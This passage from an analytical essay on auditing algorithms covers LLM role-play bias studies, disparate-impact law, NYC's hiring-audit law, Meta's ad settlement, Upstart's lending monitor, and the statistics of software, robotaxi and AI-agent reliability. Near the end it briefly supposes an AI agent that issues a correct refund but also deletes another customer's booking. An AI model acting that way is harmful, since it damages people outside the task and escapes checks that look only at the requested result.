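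More recent work has looked beyond hiring. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities and political views and choose between two everyday actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. From 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, the study collected 506 cases in which the model's choices differed significantly between groups.

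The 506 cases are weak evidence of how common bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for it and could generate another scenario, up to three times, if one showed no gap. Four attempts with a 5% error rate could produce at most about 150 cases by chance, so many of the 506 are probably real. But these are differences in how a model plays a character, and showing that it treats users or job applicants differently would take a separate test.

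They then asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved review. Participants gave less weight to the size of the gap than to whether the stakes were high or whether every member of a group had made the same choice. Some accepted a gap because it matched their own stereotypes. One participant objected that the model had made women too fearful of a stranger, while another found the same behaviour realistic. Consulting the public can therefore help an auditor choose what to test, but the public may overlook the most familiar prejudices.

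Auditors who test thousands of a language model's written answers may use a second model to grade them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges. An auditor would need to know whether the judge gives the same answer the same grade twice, and whether its grades agree with other evidence. If the judge shares the first model's biases, it could grade a biased answer as fair.

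### What the law asks

Under Title VII, the main US law against employment discrimination, a gap in selection rates is not enough to make an employer liable. A worker has to show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. A test with an impact ratio of 0.6 can therefore be lawful, and a ratio of 0.88 does not guarantee that a test is lawful.

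Even the first step is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department published on June 9, argues that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid racial disparities in their results. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better on a promotion exam and the city had to choose between risking a lawsuit and throwing out the results. On the opinion's reading, an employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

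Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. This test seems more useful for the hiring program, because a business can have a rational reason to buy software that is bad at choosing nurses.

The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparate impact after the rescission. Auditors could still use the four-fifths rule as a convention, but it would have much less official support.

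EU law has never had a fixed threshold for discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which statistics to admit. Wachter and her colleagues think this flexibility is desirable and makes it impossible to fully automate a test of legal fairness. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that lawyers and computer scientists both tend to leave their moral assumptions unstated.

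Wachter and colleagues do want courts to have a standard set of statistics. They propose *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, within categories that might explain the difference. Suppose the program puts forward 10% of applicants for the hospital's specialist posts and 40% of applicants for its general posts. If 300 men and 100 women apply for the specialist posts, and 100 men and 300 women apply for the general ones, the program puts forward 70 men and 130 women. Men make up 55% of all the applicants it rejects and 35% of all those it puts forward, but within each type of post the two shares are the same.

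The vendor would say that the second comparison clears the program. A male applicant might answer that the hospital's advertisements had steered men towards the posts that were harder to get. A judge given both comparisons still has to decide which is relevant.

### "A third party measured it, so it is fair"

The vendor's brochure relies on this argument, which has several unstated premises. The auditor must have done the arithmetic correctly, which is usually safe to assume. The sample must be large enough, and similar enough to future applicants, to support conclusions about them. If the auditor measured errors, the records of who was a good nurse must be accurate. The groups the auditor compared must also not contain a badly treated subgroup that the comparison missed. An auditor with enough data and access can investigate all of these premises.

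The argument also assumes that the auditor chose the right measure and that a good result on it is enough for fairness, and no measurement can establish either. The program in the first row of the earlier table passes on precision and fails on selection rates, and another auditor could honestly report the opposite for the program in the last row.

A regulator can reply that it doesn't need to solve this problem. It can choose a measure, name the groups, set the cut-off and sample size, and require the whole 95% interval to be above 0.8. The auditor can then test that narrow claim without a theory of fairness. Someone also had to choose a method for testing fuel economy, and having that test helps car buyers.

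I think this reply works for the narrow claim. It also gives the moral choice to a public body that voters can criticise, rather than to the vendor. Wachter and colleagues warn that if developers can choose their own measures, would-be discriminators will pick the ones that suit them. But they also worry that developers will fix thresholds in code, which would take decisions away from judges. A regulator could reduce that risk by treating a pass as evidence and letting a rejected applicant dispute it. None of this makes the broad claim true, so the regulator should also control what the vendor may print in its brochure.

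### Whether unfairness is easier to prove

An auditor can often show that an algorithm is unfair with less evidence than it would take to show that it is fair. The hospital's records for 200 older applicants were enough to show a very large gap, but its records for all 1,000 applicants weren't enough to establish that the program treats men and women alike.

But a gap alone does not prove unfairness. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any imperfect scoring system will fail some reasonable measure, so a critic who can choose the measure afterwards will nearly always find a failure. Searching hundreds of subgroups makes this even easier. To show unfairness, the critic, like the vendor, must explain why the chosen measure matters in this case, and must also address the possibility that the gap reflects something the job really requires.

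The strongest evidence of unfairness comes from tests that leave little room for such explanations. If the program gives a lower score to the same application when only the year of graduation changes, the vendor can hardly say that the older nurse was less qualified. A few hundred such pairs could make a convincing case. If the scores stay the same, the auditor has ruled out one way the program could discriminate against older nurses, but the program may still discriminate in another way.

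An auditor can sometimes also prove a narrow claim of fairness. If the program selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,750 of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the program meets the four-fifths rule for men and women at that cut-off, as long as the applicants and the program stay the same.

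## Fairness checks in practice: hiring, housing advertisements and lending

Few real audits have 20,000 applicants, complete records and a program that stays the same. Three American cases show what outside reviewers have managed to check with less: a New York City law on hiring tools, a federal settlement over Meta's housing advertisements, and an agreement between the online lender Upstart and two advocacy groups.

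### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. An independent auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

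Local Law 144 does not set a passing threshold. If a tool put forward black applicants at a third of the rate for white applicants, the employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply, though it might lose a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. The law also leaves out age, so an audit of the hospital's hiring program could omit any check for bias against older nurses.

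Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same program, and only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its recruiters' work.

### Employers that published nothing

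For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked through the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

Nobody could say how many of the other employers had broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, emailed their notices to applicants, or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Some may have seen a bad result and not published it. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, where an outsider finds no evidence that a firm complied but cannot call this a violation without knowing whether the law applied to the firm.

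This also makes the published results hard to interpret. By Wright and colleagues' estimate, an employer that ignores the law risks at most $547,500 a year in fines, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. An employer with a bad result therefore has a good reason to conclude that its tool is out of scope. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If ten employers with good results publish them and only one with a bad result does, 91% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

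### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16% used "test data", which the law allows when an employer has too few applicants for a statistically significant audit. The rest did not make clear which they used. In at least one case the test data was worthless because the auditor had filled in the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores do not depend on race, so an audit like this would tend to find no bias however badly the tool treated real people.

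Audits based on real records can also mislead, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.6, while nine other employers of the same size select half of each. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.96. In theory, an employer could rely on an audit that included none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some of the same results. Pooling may explain the overlap, but someone who read only one of the reports would not have known about it.

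Just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller sample, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single report contained about 30 ratios on average, so most of them could be high while one or two were low. With that many comparisons, and some very small groups, chance will also produce some low ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparisons of men and women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants, while the other sets showed no clear pattern. These results are a good reason to examine some of the tools more closely, though they do not show that half the tools discriminate. The law does not require anyone to carry out that closer examination.

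Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Often the auditor had excluded a small group when choosing the comparison group but still reported that group's ratio, or had read the rule differently in some other way.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants do not always state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation as long as they report how many there were.

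Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. Let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate must then lie between two limits:

s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit assumes that it selected them all. If the tool selected 40 of 100 known black applicants and 50 applicants did not state their race, the published rate is 0.40, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.27 (40/150) to 0.60 (90/150). Suppose the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 0.50. The published impact ratio is then exactly 0.80, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. A ratio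 of 1.20 would mean that the tool selected black applicants at a higher rate than the comparison group.

By this method, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might actually have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

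An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work, because the employer knows which of the unknown applicants its tool selected. If it selected 20 of the 50, the rate for black applicants is lowest if all 30 rejected people were black and none of the 20 selected people were. That gives 40/130, or 0.31. The opposite assumption gives 60/120, or 0.50. The impact ratio must be between 0.62 and 1.00, a range that still includes the pass mark but excludes the worst cases. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require auditors to report selection rates for applicants of unknown race or sex, which Local Law 144 does not require.

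A typical audit therefore reports only the rates at which the tool selected different groups, among applicants in the data who stated their race and sex. If the audit pooled several employers' data, those rates may not hold for any one of them. Some vendors claimed far more. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave passes even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

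The law led a few dozen organisations to publish figures that they would probably have kept private otherwise, but there is much less evidence that it led anyone to change a tool. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Publication was also patchy. The law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The new reports often replaced the old ones at the same web address.

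### Enforcement by complaint

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. Mayuga also said that there had been few complaints and that the department would continue with an "education-first approach".

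In December 2025, the state comptroller's office published an audit of the department's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes problems with the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, conducts these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Nobody has proved the 17 violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully.

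The sample also favored compliant employers. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. This excluded employers that had published nothing, so the review missed what may be the most common way to break the law.

The low number of complaints is weak evidence too. State auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even with a working helpline, an applicant would have to know that the employer had used a tool, that the law covered it, and that the required audit was missing.

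The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review bias audits more carefully and to track whether employers renewed them each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. State auditors concluded that the law allowed the department to investigate without a complaint, but that it rarely did so. Wright and colleagues had thought the department lacked that power.

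The city has since become more aggressive. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division for data-dependent investigations. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

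Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would mostly produce more published ratios, because that is all the law requires. Illinois took the more direct approach of prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, effective January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### Meta's housing advertisements

A landlord can ask Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to show an advertisement to everyone in a city, and Meta's algorithms may still show it mostly to white users because they predict those users are more likely to click. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics the Act protects, such as race and sex. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, describes the settlement that a court approved a few days later. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty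 at the time, and stopped using a tool that found new audiences for housing advertisements. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. The settlement contained no admission or finding that Meta had broken the law.

Unlike Local Law 144, the settlement had numerical targets, which use counts of *impressions*. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one user. Let E be a group's share of all the impressions that people who fit the advertiser's targeting received, from any advertiser, in the past 30 days. Let D be the group's share of the impressions of this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences across groups:

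variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|

If men and women each account for half of the earlier impressions, but men receive 40% of the impressions of a housing advertisement and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. That is the share of impressions Meta would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. The system tries to do this by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids in the automatic auctions that decide which advertisement each user sees. Meta does not hold data on users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

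In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10% and what share within 5%. They appointed Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta had proposed, to check the results every four months. The table shows Guidehouse's findings for advertisements with at least 300 impressions, from reports published in March and October 2024.

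| Share of advertisements with | Target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |

In both periods, Meta also met the higher targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, and Guidehouse verified compliance for the months in between.

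Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly on every target in its March report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), and again in October. Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so the matches show only that Meta applied the formula correctly to those totals. Guidehouse could check the totals themselves only indirectly, by creating artificial data and running it through the earlier steps of Meta's calculation.

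That work was still useful, because Meta found a fault in how it sampled users for the baseline while following up the results. For about five weeks in late 2023, roughly a quarter of its samples contained fewer users than it had requested. Meta had met one of the race targets by only 1.2 percentage points, so a small error might have changed the result. Guidehouse estimated the effect and concluded that Meta would have passed anyway. It also found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning a user to a race, although it considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

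### What the reviewer did not measure

According to the Justice Department, Meta had to give Guidehouse any information it needed to verify that the agreed targets were met, and a court could settle disputes over that information. But the targets did not cover how many people saw an advertisement or what it cost. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied both by buying advertisements as any customer could.

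They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each with a one-day budget of $20. The audiences were lists of North Carolina voters with equal numbers of men and women and of black and white people. They labelled only one advertisement in each pair as housing, which turned the system on for that advertisement. The advertisements were for unrelated things, such as a hair product, golf and college courses, because Meta may reject a real housing advertisement that lacks the label.

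With the system off, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race. With the system on, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. However, Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of their own advertisements with the system on. This guaranteed that those advertisements would come out fairly close to the baseline. The result is still informative, because the hair product and golf advertisements would normally attract very different audiences, and the system brought them much closer together.

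But on average, the labelled advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less often when the system was on. This is *levelling down*, where a gap narrows because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Imana and colleagues tried dividing an advertiser's budget between groups instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. The losses therefore seem to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

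The settlement's definitions also leave gaps. If Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions would split evenly, although 100 times as many men had seen it. Every advertisement also counts equally towards the targets, however many people it reaches. One target lets 19% of advertisements exceed the limit on race. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the 19% with the most impressions accounted for 79% of the total, so Meta could in principle have exempted most impressions from the limit and still met the target. Imana and colleagues do not claim that it did this, and the reviewer could test for it by comparing the number of impressions for advertisements that met the limit with the number for those that did not.

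Using Meta's totals, Guidehouse therefore found that the agreed share of housing advertisements stayed within the agreed variance in each period it checked. It did not establish whether more black families, or more people in any group, saw advertisements for homes.

Still, Meta changed its conduct far more than New York's employers did. It withdrew one tool, built another and met its race targets by wider margins over time. It also extended the system to advertisements for jobs and credit, where it had no legal targets, but the effect there was much weaker. Black users made up 43% to 44% of the audience for the hair advertisement when Imana and colleagues labelled it as housing, 55% to 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, and 60% to 65% when they left it unlabelled. An outsider who knew only that Meta used the same system for housing, employment and credit would have expected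 similar results.

The settlement provided for reviews until at least June 2026, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta no longer has to show a reviewer that it meets the targets, although it is still subject to the Fair Housing Act.

### The monitor at Upstart

Upstart's model uses education and work history as well as credit records to help banks decide whom to lend to. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's loan terms for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

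That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, would examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. American lenders generally may not ask personal loan applicants about their race, so the monitor had to estimate it, as Meta did. It found that the model approved black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants.

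The monitor then looked for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a different version of the model that would serve the lender's purpose with a smaller gap. American discrimination law uses the same idea in hiring cases. Neither Guidehouse nor the New York auditors had to search for such an alternative. Doing so comes closer than their checks did to addressing whether a gap is justified.

The search led to a dispute over accuracy. Suppose Upstart's model approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and 5.0% of its borrowers default. An alternative approves 59 and 49, a ratio of 0.83, but 5.1% default. A lender can object that a tenth of a percentage point is a lot of money across billions of dollars of loans, and that people who default are worse off for having borrowed. A critic can reply that if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the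 default figures, the lender has not shown that the alternative is worse. A lender that rejects every alternative that measures as less accurate will almost never have to change its model.

The monitorship ended without the monitor and Upstart agreeing on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to make its model fairer. More data would not have resolved the disagreement, because it was about how much a fairer model is worth.

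The monitor established that the version of Upstart's model it tested approved black and white applicants at different rates, and that a narrower gap was possible with some loss of accuracy. It did not establish that Upstart's lending was fair, or that it was unlawful. After the original criticism, Upstart changed how its model used borrowers' colleges. But the agreement was voluntary, and the monitor could not order Upstart to adopt a different model.

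### What weak audits are worth

Defenders of these checks can argue that even a weak audit makes information public that other people can use. Wright and colleagues, who are critical of Local Law 144, accept that it increased the information available about some hiring tools and created business for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues caught the random scores because an employer or vendor had to publish the report that contained them. The city took the 32 companies it reviewed from researchers' lists of published audits, and the state used those lists to show how badly the city had reviewed them. Imana and colleagues could criticise the formula in Meta's settlement because it was public.

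This is a good argument for publication, but the record on pressure is more mixed. Meta changed its system because a settlement set numerical targets that a court could enforce. In New York, the law attached no consequences to a bad ratio, and the main visible effect of the criticism was that officials promised to enforce the law better.

A weak audit can also do harm if people believe it. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result for a tool in green, even though the audit had used only test data. A rejected applicant who saw it might reasonably decide not to complain. In that case, the public would have been better off with no audit, unless a researcher noticed that it relied on test data.

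New York could keep most of the benefits and reduce this risk at fairly low cost. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep all of them, including old ones, on one public website. The city could also require each large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. Investigators could then check that statement against the employer's software contracts, whereas now they can see only that no audit has been posted. This requirement would not by itself make hiring fairer.

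## What it means to test whether an algorithm is reliable

A hiring tool can treat groups alike without working well. The random scores in one New York audit would tend to make any hiring tool look fair, but they would not help a hospital identify good nurses. *Reliability* is how consistently a system performs its intended function under stated conditions over a stated period. For the hiring program, the function might be to give every complete application a score that a panel of senior nurses would accept, and the period might be one recruitment round.

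Reliability is related to accuracy, robustness and safety. Accuracy is the share of answers that a system gets right. Robustness is how well it works when conditions differ from the stated ones, for example when an applicant uploads a crooked scan. Safety concerns the harm that failures do. A program that crashed every two weeks would be unreliable but mostly an inconvenience, while one that rejected every nurse over fifty would be consistent and do a lot of harm.

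The right measure of reliability depends on how a system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest failures per demand for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, and failures over time for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously. They also point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another.

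### What a clean record shows

Suppose an auditor runs the hiring program on n applications and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor then finds the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

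If a program passes n trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. With 300 clean trials, an auditor can rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100 at that confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and 1 in a million takes about three million. If the program fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the auditor needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000.

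The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, that someone notices every failure, that the program stays the same throughout, and that the trials are independent. If an auditor makes 30,000 applications by changing the names on 100 originals, the results are much weaker evidence than 30,000 independent trials would be.

### Lessons from critical software

Engineers ran into this limit long before modern AI. Civil aviation usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait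 for the first failure would still be about 114 years.

Fixing faults as they are found does not solve the problem, because testing tends to find the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose reliability rose less than fourfold while its running time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired version.

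Littlewood and Strigini put the same point in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, she would need to have believed in roughly that figure beforehand. Claims of extreme reliability therefore rest mainly on trust in the design and the people who built it. Littlewood and Strigini still held this view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulator and the method for checking the program's answers then limited confidence.

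The hiring program doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight control system, and the vendor could probably run 30,000 old applications through it in a day. Butler and Finelli accept that some slow systems are feasible to test because testers can run them much faster than they run in real use. But testers also have to judge each output, and a bad score isn't obvious the way a crash is. A senior nurse who took five minutes per application would need 2,500 hours to assess all 30,000.

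### Test miles and automated cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If the cars did have fatal crashes at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

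The evidence has since come from putting driverless cars on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. The difference is very large, but the figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths alone. The 82% figure depends on an adjustment for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

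*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

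None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence about the risk of death. At the human rate, cars covering that distance would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

The comparison has other limits. Deciding what to count was subjective. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which reduces injuries without improving the driving. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate. The mileage figures came from Waymo, and no other company published enough data for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Even so, these limits are unlikely to account for a gap this large, and the result agrees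 with studies that used other methods.

These results exclude freeways. California later barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", on November 11, 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Three cars had driven into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had paused its freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides in late July. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the latest incidents.

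The ban is compatible with the good crash figures because closed lanes make up a tiny part of the 271 million miles. To show that its cars enter closed construction zones less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry, and more miles on ordinary streets would not count toward that total.

### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files or changing a booking. Butler and Finelli's formula for the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to agents, with n as the number of actions. The table shows how often an agent would finish a task without error.

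| Success rate at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% at each step to finish 95% of 100-step tasks without an error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes the table too pessimistic, but an early mistake such as a wrong date can also spoil every later step. Auditors therefore have to test the agent on whole tasks, more than once.

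Repetition matters because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose one agent always handles nine of ten kinds of refund correctly and always fails on the tenth, while another fails at random on one attempt in ten. Both are 90% accurate. If each agent attempts every kind five times, the predictable one gets all five right on 90% of the kinds, and the erratic one on only about 59%. An airline could send the tenth kind of refund to its staff, but it couldn't do the same for the erratic agent's failures, because they could occur on any kind.

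Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

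Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

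The exact size of the lag depends on how Rabanser and colleagues defined and weighted their measures, and they used only one agent design for each benchmark. Their definition of reliability is broader than the one above because it includes robustness and safety. But they leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that agents' failures are mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic, and recommends checking everything an agent did during a task. An agent that issues the right refund but also deletes another customer's booking would pass a check of the refund alone.

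Agent tests are usually far too small to rule out catastrophic failures. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 trials. Even if an agent did nothing catastrophic in any of them, the 3/n upper bound on its catastrophic failure rate would be 2.3%. At that rate, an airline handling 10,000 requests a day would have more than 200 catastrophic failures daily. The true bound is higher, because five attempts at the same task are not independent.

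### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

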